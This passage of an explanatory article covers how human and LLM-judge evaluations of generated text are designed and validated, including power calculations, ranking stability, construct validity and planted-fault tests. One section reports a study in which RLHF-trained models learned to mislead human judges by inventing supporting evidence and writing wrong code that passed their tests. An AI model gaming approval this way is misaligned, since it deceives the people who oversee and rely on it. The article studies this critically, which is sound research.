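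The original teams had all agreed to help and had kept their records. Studies by teams that never replied may repeat less well.

### How many ratings, and from how many people?

Some failures to repeat a result need no explanation beyond chance. Suppose that, over all possible texts and readers, A would win 55% of comparisons with B. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard significance test at the 5% level. Statisticians call this 80% power. The number of independent comparisons it needs is roughly

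*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The bottom of the fraction is the square of A's lead over an even split, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

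If system A's true win rate is 55%, a team that runs 170 comparisons, the median number of items in Mei and colleagues' sample, would have only about a one in four chance of a significant result. Two such teams would both get one only about once in 15 attempts. A team that did find A significantly better would overestimate its win rate, because A has to win about 57.5% of the comparisons to reach significance. Dhar and colleagues include both low power and inflated effects in their review of recurring concerns about evaluation.

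The formula also assumes that every comparison is independent, which fails when one person makes many of them. A rater who likes short summaries will keep choosing the shorter one, so their tenth answer adds less information than their first. If each rater gives *m* answers, and answers from the same rater correlate at *ρ*, then

effective number = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose 20 people give 10 ratings each, and ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The effective number of independent ratings is then 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105. If five people had given 40 ratings each, it would be about 41. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook, but it reduces the effective number of ratings by about half in the first case and four fifths in the second.

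Collecting more ratings from the same 20 people doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number can't exceed 20 / 0.1 = 200. To get the equivalent of 780 independent comparisons at 10 per person, the team would need nearly 1,500 comparisons from about 150 people. Most of the experiments repeated for ReproNLP had far fewer raters than that. They could still detect large differences, and their results could hold for the particular people who took part, but they had little chance of detecting a small preference among readers in general.

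Ratings of the same text are not independent, because most raters will like an unusually good summary. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* used mixed-effects ordinal regression to test for significant differences. This kind of model can account for strict raters and easy texts, and it treats a 4 as higher than a 3 without assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. It can estimate how uncertain the result is, but it can't make up for having too few raters.

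### Designing a study that gives the same ranking twice

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how to spread its ratings over texts and raters. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) compared ways to do this by how often a repeated study would confirm the original.

Their measure, stable ranking probability, works on pairs of studies with the same design. Suppose system A is significantly better than both B and C in the original study, but the difference between B and C isn't significant. The repeat confirms the original result if A again ranks above both, whether or not the differences are significant. The order of B and C doesn't matter. If C ranks above A, the repeat fails, even if A still ranks above B. The stable ranking probability is the share of study pairs in which the repeat confirms the original result.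 Under this rule, the near-tie between the two systems for long summaries would have counted against the original only if the original difference had been significant.

The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings of segments translated from English into German and Chinese, with three professional translators rating each document. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings instead of running hundreds of real studies.

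The biggest improvement came from giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater, as Freitag and colleagues had done to protect against harsh raters. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with unrestricted assignment. It required no extra ratings.

Having one person rate each translation also made the ranking more repeatable than having two people rate half as many. The documents differed so much that covering more of them helped more than getting a second rating of each. But researchers who use this design can't calculate agreement between raters, because no two people rate the same text. People usually rely on that statistic to judge whether a study is reliable.

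Low agreement on single texts was in fact a poor guide to agreement on systems. When the researchers compared how pairs of raters ranked the systems, they found these average correlations (Kendall's tau):

| | On a single document | Over all shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| English to Chinese | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The raters of Chinese agreed less about each document than the raters of German, but more about which systems were best. This may explain why German rankings were more stable when all raters did equal amounts of work, while Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of it. Riley and colleagues recommend dividing the work equally and training raters to reduce the differences between them, but only their German results support the equal division.

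Researchers can also adjust for raters' strictness after collecting the scores. One method subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides by the spread of those scores, so that all raters have the same average and spread. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that this doesn't necessarily make ratings comparable. In the simulations, it made rankings more stable, mostly in studies that had assigned texts carelessly. It helps much less when each rater judges all the systems.

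All these raters were professionals who knew the task well, and crowdworkers may need a different design. Riley and colleagues mention an earlier translation study with non-experts that concluded a text needs at least 15 ratings for a reliable score. The simulated studies also drew their raters for each language from a single pool of six or seven people, so they can't show how much a ranking would change with entirely new raters.

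The measure also passes any study too small to find a significant difference, because such a study reports no differences that a repeat could contradict. Readers should therefore ask how many differences a design detects as well as how often they hold up.

*STABLEVAL* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each rater is, uses these estimates when it scores the systems, and checks how much the ranking changes when only some raters are included. This should help if the unreliable raters are careless. But a method that estimates reliability from agreement with others may also give less weight to someone like the nurse, who read carefully and needed something different.

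Riley and colleagues acknowledge that making a ranking more stable could move it further from the true one. For example, if the invented team recruited only readers who prefer short summaries, A would beat B by 1.5 points instead of 0.3, and almost every repeat with the same kind of reader would again rank A above B.

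## How can one test what the ratings measure?

A team can state the conclusion it wants to draw, list what must be true for the ratings to support it, and then look for evidence that something on the list is false. Getting the same ranking twice isn't enough to support the conclusion, because raters can repeat the same mistake.

This approach comes from educational and psychological testing. Xiao and colleagues draw on the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that researchers should validate the inferences they draw from a score rather than the test that produced it. For example, ratings may be good evidence that readers liked system A but poor evidence that A gets its facts right. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, add that validity is a matter of degree.

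One example comes from American healthcare, where software picked patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and assumed that their care would cost the most. But costs also depend on whether people can get care. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs, and only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was assuming that costs reflected needs. A team makes the same kind of mistake if it reads "raters found this accurate" as "this is accurate" without checking.

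### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. Suppose the invented team has rewritten its form to ask about accuracy, and again gets 4.1 for system A and 3.8 for system B:

| Level | The team's version |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people may mean by the word | "Accurate" could mean true, faithful to the article, precise or not misleading |
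| Systematized concept: the definition the team chooses | The article supports every statement in the summary |
| Measurement instruments: the means of getting a number | The question, the instructions, the choice of raters and the rule for averaging |
| Measurements | 4.1 and 3.8 |

Considering the levels separately shows who can help with each. A newspaper editor who knows no statistics can say whether the definition omits something important, such as a misleading headline. Whether the form captures the definition is a more technical question.

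Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from naming a concept to writing the rating form, which leaves raters to define the concept. They mention two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype people. The crowdworkers who helped build these tests had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

For the team to conclude that A's summaries are more accurate, several things must hold:

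- Raters notice statements that the article doesn't support.
- They lower the accuracy rating for those statements, and don't lower it for clumsy writing.
- Their ratings agree with a more careful check of the same summaries.
- The ratings put summaries that clearly differ in accuracy in the right order.

If the team also wants to tell a newspaper to use A, it needs evidence that readers end up better informed. Four kinds of test cover this list. The results of a test apply only to its raters, texts and purpose, so Wallach and colleagues say researchers must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new setting.

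### Planting a fault

The most direct test is to damage a text in one known way and see which ratings fall:

1. Choose texts with as few faults as possible, so that a new fault makes a difference.
2. Make copies with one change each, such as a false date or several misspellings.
3. Write down which ratings should fall and which should stay the same.
4. Show the original and the damaged copy to different raters, so that nobody can find the change by comparing them.
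5. For each criterion, compare the average ratings of the two versions.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 changes of this kind. One example is a summary of a chat in which Josh plans to call Brian after work. They created a contradiction by writing that Josh would not call, damaged the coherence by swapping sentences, and damaged the grammar by misspelling words.

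Step 3 matters because one criterion can include another. Hu and colleagues define fluency to include grammar, so misspellings should lower the ratings for both, but not the rating for contradictions. They tested LLM judges rather than crowdworkers, and found that even GPT-4, now an old model, confused the criteria. The same procedure would work with people.

These are invented results for three groups of raters, given as changes from the undamaged text:

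| Planted fault | Rating | Careful raters | Raters who judge by polish | Raters with a halo effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False date | Accuracy | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| False date | Fluency | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Misspellings | Accuracy | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Misspellings | Fluency | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The raters who judge by polish miss the false date and lower the accuracy rating for bad spelling, so their "accuracy" score measures how well a text reads. The raters with a halo effect notice both faults but lower both ratings for either one, so their scores can show that a text has a fault but not which kind.

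Showing that a score stayed the same takes more ratings than showing that it fell. If ratings typically differ from the average by one point, about 63 independent ratings of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of half a point. If the two averages turn out equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −0.35 to +0.35. The team could not rule out a halo effect of a third of a point, which is larger than the gap between its two systems.

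Researchers don't need experts to judge the results of this test, because they know what they changed. But planted faults, like the misplaced Hudson River in the hotel study, may be easier to spot than those a system makes itself, so researchers should plant subtle faults as well as obvious ones. They can find realistic examples among their own systems' errors.

Not everyone will see every change as a fault, either. Hu and colleagues put sentences into the passive voice to make them less fluent. Their example is clumsy, but a reader who doesn't mind the passive has no reason to give an ordinary passive sentence a lower mark. The researchers sensibly had people check that the changes had the intended effects. Hosking and colleagues' test avoids this problem for some criteria because it puts a response under the wrong request without changing the response itself.

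### Convergence and separation

One can also compare experts' ratings with a crowd's, as Xiao and colleagues did between experts. This tests convergent validity (agreement on the same quality) and discriminant validity (less agreement across different qualities).

Suppose that crowdworkers and experts rate the same 200 summaries for accuracy and fluency, and the experts check every statement against the article. The correlations between their ratings are:

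| | Crowd fluency | Expert accuracy | Expert fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd accuracy | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Crowd fluency | – | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Expert accuracy | – | – | 0.20 |

The crowd's accuracy ratings correlate with the experts' accuracy ratings at only 0.35, but with the crowd's fluency ratings at 0.70. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that each pair of ratings has in common, about 12% and 49% respectively.

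The crowdworkers were apparently responding to good prose when they rated accuracy. Their accuracy ratings correlate more strongly with the experts' fluency ratings (0.50) than with the experts' accuracy ratings (0.35). A worker's passing mood can't explain this, because different people gave the two sets of ratings. It is also unlikely that fluent summaries really are more accurate, because the experts' own ratings of the two qualities correlate at only 0.20.

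Random error could also lower the correlation with the experts. Xiao and colleagues note that two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both groups' accuracy ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8. The observed correlation of 0.35 is less than half that ceiling, so random error doesn't fully explain it. If the crowd's reliability were only 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.4, and the team would mostly need more raters.

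In this example, among summaries that the crowd rated equally fluent, its accuracy ratings would still correlate with the experts' at about 0.35. Workers seem to have caught some errors, but fluency affected their ratings much more. The team could use the ratings to choose summaries for a proper check, but shouldn't use them to claim that A is more accurate, especially if A's summaries are also more fluent.

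Jacobs and Wallach say that two measures should correlate only as far as the things they measure are related, so the goal isn't zero correlation between criteria. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans a social group. Much demeaning text is hostile, so ratings of demeaning text and ratings of hostile text should be somewhat correlated. If they were nearly identical, though, raters might be reacting to any hostility at all.

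### Known differences

When other evidence has already established which texts are better, the ratings should rank those texts higher. Jacobs and Wallach call a broader version of this idea hypothesis validity, meaning that the measurements support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct.

The team might ask specialists to check real summaries against their articles and sort them into four groups, with no errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more. It then shows them to new crowdworkers and compares the average accuracy ratings:

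| Errors found by specialists | Ratings that pass | Ratings that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| One | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Two or three | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Four or more | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Four groups make a stronger test than two because, if the ratings were meaningless, two groups would be ranked correctly by chance half the time, but four groups only one time in 24.

The groups should be similar in other ways. If the summaries with the most errors are also the worst written, workers who judge only by style will pass the test. The differences between groups should also be about as small as the one the team wants to interpret. Workers who can tell a perfect summary from one with ten errors may not be able to tell A from B.

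Differences in quality that everyone accepts can be hard to find. Karpinska and colleagues could reasonably assume that human stories were better than GPT-2's, but that assumption may not hold for current models.

If ratings fail a test, either the definition or the instrument may be at fault. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with another instrument based on the same definition. For example, if the crowd's ratings fail but ratings from a program that checks each statement against the article pass, the definition is probably fine and the problem is with the form or the workers.

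### Outcomes for readers

Ratings may also need to predict what happens when people use a text. The team could give each reader a summary by A or B at random, take it away, and ask factual questions about the news. If A's higher accuracy rating predicts how well its summaries inform these readers, those given A's summaries should answer more questions correctly than those given B's.

Readers differ in what they already know, so the team would need many of them. If B's readers got 70% of the questions right and A's got 75%, the team would need about 1,250 independent answers per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

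*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early study of training on human approval, shows how much approval and correctness can differ. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

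The judges were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
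|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, trained to pass simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training raised approval but barely improved correctness. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the increase. The reading models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Some of the programs were wrong but passed every test the judges thought of.

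Mistakes were likely because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read carefully in three minutes. The researchers rewarded the programming models for passing the two simplest tests available, rather than directly for human approval, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

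The study still shows a problem with validating a rating only once. The same kind of judges, with the same instructions and pay, were much less accurate after the model was trained. If a team had shown that its raters could spot errors in the untrained model's answers, it would have been wrong to assume they still could after the model learned to win approval.

### Emotional support beyond user preference

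Defining good emotional support is harder than counting wrong answers. A recent study suggests that a general helpfulness rating can miss an important part of what makes support good.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times: without a role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. They then measured how much each reply comforted the person (Soothe), offered another way to see the situation (Reframe), and agreed with the person's account of what had happened and who was to blame (Endorse).

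Giving the model the role of a friend or a therapist made its replies more comforting. Compared with replies written without a role, the friend replies endorsed the person's account more, by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist replies endorsed it less, by 0.10.

The researchers then showed 90 of the replies to 94 US adults from Prolific. The workers' average helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were 2.73 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The workers also looked for the same behaviours as two clinically trained raters. By majority vote, they found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. When both trained raters judged an endorsing behaviour absent, the workers agreed 86% of the time.

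A developer who looked only at helpfulness would have seen little difference between the friend and the therapist. But the study doesn't show that the workers were wrong about which reply was more helpful. Endorsement can be the right response when someone has been treated unfairly. The trained raters also often disagreed about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how anyone felt or behaved afterwards.

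The study therefore doesn't test outcomes. It identifies a behaviour that might reinforce a harmful view of a situation and shows that helpfulness ratings don't detect it. To find out whether the behaviour does harm, researchers would have to follow people who had themselves asked for support, ideally over many conversations.

### When preference is the construct

For some products, such as jokes and bedtime stories, the developer wants to know what users prefer. If people choose one joke over another, there may be no separate fact about quality that they could get wrong and an expert could correct. A team that claims only that readers prefer one text to another can treat readers' choices as direct evidence.

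An evaluation based on crowdworkers' preferences still has to show that the workers and the conditions in which they read match the intended use. Workers on Prolific may not share the tastes of parents who read stories to their children. A preference for one story may also fade after reading twenty in the same style. An outcome test could check whether the parents come back for more stories.

The defence is much weaker when people are trying to get something right. Wen and colleagues paid their judges more for correct decisions, so judges who approved a wrong answer had failed by their own standard, and we can call that a mistake without overruling their values.

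Emotional support falls in between. One person may want only sympathy, while another would be upset to learn later that a chatbot had encouraged a needless quarrel. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder conflict. It gives a chatbot credit for asking a clarifying question when a request lacks important information, but acknowledges that an experienced user might prefer an immediate answer based on a guess. A developer can respect that preference and still want to know how often the chatbot guesses. User preference and the frequency of guessing are different things to measure, and a single average would hide the conflict between them.

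### Can an LLM judge check or replace the crowd?

An LLM judge can rate thousands of texts at low cost and without fatigue, but few researchers check whether its ratings measure what they intend. Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' sample that used LLM judges, 254 (37%) explicitly compared them with human judgments, which is less than 8% of all 3,334 papers. Another 179 papers used both people and LLM judges without reporting a comparison, although in about three quarters of these, both rated at least one of the same criteria.

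When researchers compared LLM judges with people, agreement depended on the criterion being rated. In a subset of 70 papers that Yang and colleagues read by hand, median correlations were moderately high for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the medians were around 0.4 or lower, and the results varied widely.

The judges may be bad at rating these criteria, but the human ratings may also be unreliable. If human fluency ratings had a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with them would be at most √0.4, or about 0.63.

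Some judges' scores have also failed to keep the criteria separate. Xiao and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge designed to rate coherence. Its scores correlated at 0.65 with experts' coherence ratings but at 0.75 with their fluency and relevance ratings, so it would have failed the separation test. Newer judges may do better, but developers have to test them to find out.

Consistency is weak evidence of what ratings measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model read submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation and score how concerned each author was about issues such as safety. Five runs gave almost identical scores, with a reliability above 0.99. But across 348 submissions, the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the concern that the same organisations reported in a survey. The scores may still be a good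 measure of what organisations emphasise in public, so whether the model failed depends on whether a researcher wants to measure that or the concern reported in the survey.

### Comparing a judge with individual workers

An LLM judge can agree with crowdworkers' average rating more closely than individual workers do. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this for HumanAgencyBench, which measures whether chatbots help people stay in control of their decisions, for example by correcting misinformation. They had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 responses, with about five workers rating each response. The judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the workers' average at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583, compared with 0.320 for individual workers and the average of the others.

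This is a good reason to prefer o3 to a single worker for predicting the crowd's average, but much weaker evidence that o3 measures support for human agency. Individual workers make random errors that a consistent judge avoids, so a judge can come closer to the average even if it shares all the crowd's misconceptions. Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. When they read cases where o3's ratings differed from the workers', they tended to agree with o3's.

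*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns such comparisons into a rule for deciding whether a model may replace human raters. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one person at a time and check whether the model's ratings or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people. Because the model is cheaper, they allow it to do slightly worse, by a margin fixed in advance. The model counts as beating a person if a statistical test shows that it falls short by less than the margin. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

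Here is an invented example with 100 items and a margin of 10 percentage points. Ties count for both sides, so the two percentages in a row can add up to more than 100:

| Person left out | Model at least as close to the others | Person at least as close to the others | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 85% | Yes |
| Ben | 84% | 86% | No |
| Carla | 92% | 80% | Yes |

The model trails Ben by only two points, but with 100 items the true gap could easily be more than ten, so it doesn't win that comparison. It beats the other two people and passes. Its scores average 88%. Calderon and colleagues call this figure the average advantage probability, and it estimates how often the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater.

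At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. This result is weakened by the fact that six models were tried with four kinds of prompt, and one success was enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to studies in which different people rate different items. It replaces one panel member with the model and tests whether the panel's agreement gets meaningfully worse. Models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

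Both tests show whether a model can replace one of these particular raters, not whether the raters were measuring the right thing. Guerdan and colleagues found that forcing raters to choose one answer can also make the wrong judge look best.

### Who is wrong when a judge and a person disagree?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a model's disagreement with a human rating can't by itself show that the model is wrong, though it is often counted as the model's error. The person may be wrong, or the text and the instructions may allow both answers.

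Three researchers repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. Each researcher labelled 100 texts per study, and 13 language models did the same with identical instructions. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha with people of 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the average between people was only 0.28, and those models' alphas with people fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

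The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. On the tasks with higher agreement, a model matched one researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, but only 66% when they didn't. For one task, the researchers wrote clearer instructions with rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people then rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with people more. The original instructions therefore probably caused much of the earlier disagreement.

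The study also included 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the researchers less than the models did. But the researchers hadn't trained together, and the task was to classify political texts, not to judge the quality of generated ones. The finding that models and people behave alike doesn't show that either is right, because the same wording could mislead both.

### Checking a judge against ratings that nobody validated

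If a team checks an LLM judge against crowd ratings without testing the ratings first, it may choose the wrong judge. Take the earlier example of ten summaries, on which raters who went by polish agreed perfectly but were right about only four. Suppose a team uses their ratings to choose between two judges:

| Judge | Agreement with the crowd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards polish | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
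| Checks every fact | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The team would choose the judge that rewards polish and reject the one that is always right. The team might then cite the chosen judge's perfect agreement with the crowd as evidence that the crowd's ratings are sound. This is circular, because the only evidence for each measure is its agreement with the other. Adding more items would make the estimate of agreement more precise, but it wouldn't make either measure more accurate.

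Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with poorly validated measures can give "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It counts new arrests as reoffending, although police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and this agreement would hide the problem they share.

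Trained raters can be a better standard if there is reason to trust them. In Chi and colleagues' study, two LLM judges agreed with the trained raters' average on endorsement at weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average. The judges may be more useful than a crowd for finding endorsement. But the trained raters disagreed with one another, which makes their average a shaky standard.

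The team needs some evidence that doesn't come from anyone's rating. It can get this by planting faults in the summaries, because it then knows which statements it changed. Suppose it puts false dates into 50 summaries, and the crowd catches 15 while the judge catches 45. The team then has good reason to trust the judge over the crowd on dates. It should also mix in unchanged summaries, since a judge that flags everything would catch all 50. And it would have to plant other kinds of fault before trusting the judge on misleading emphasis or missing qualifications, which may be harder for a model to detect than a wrong number.
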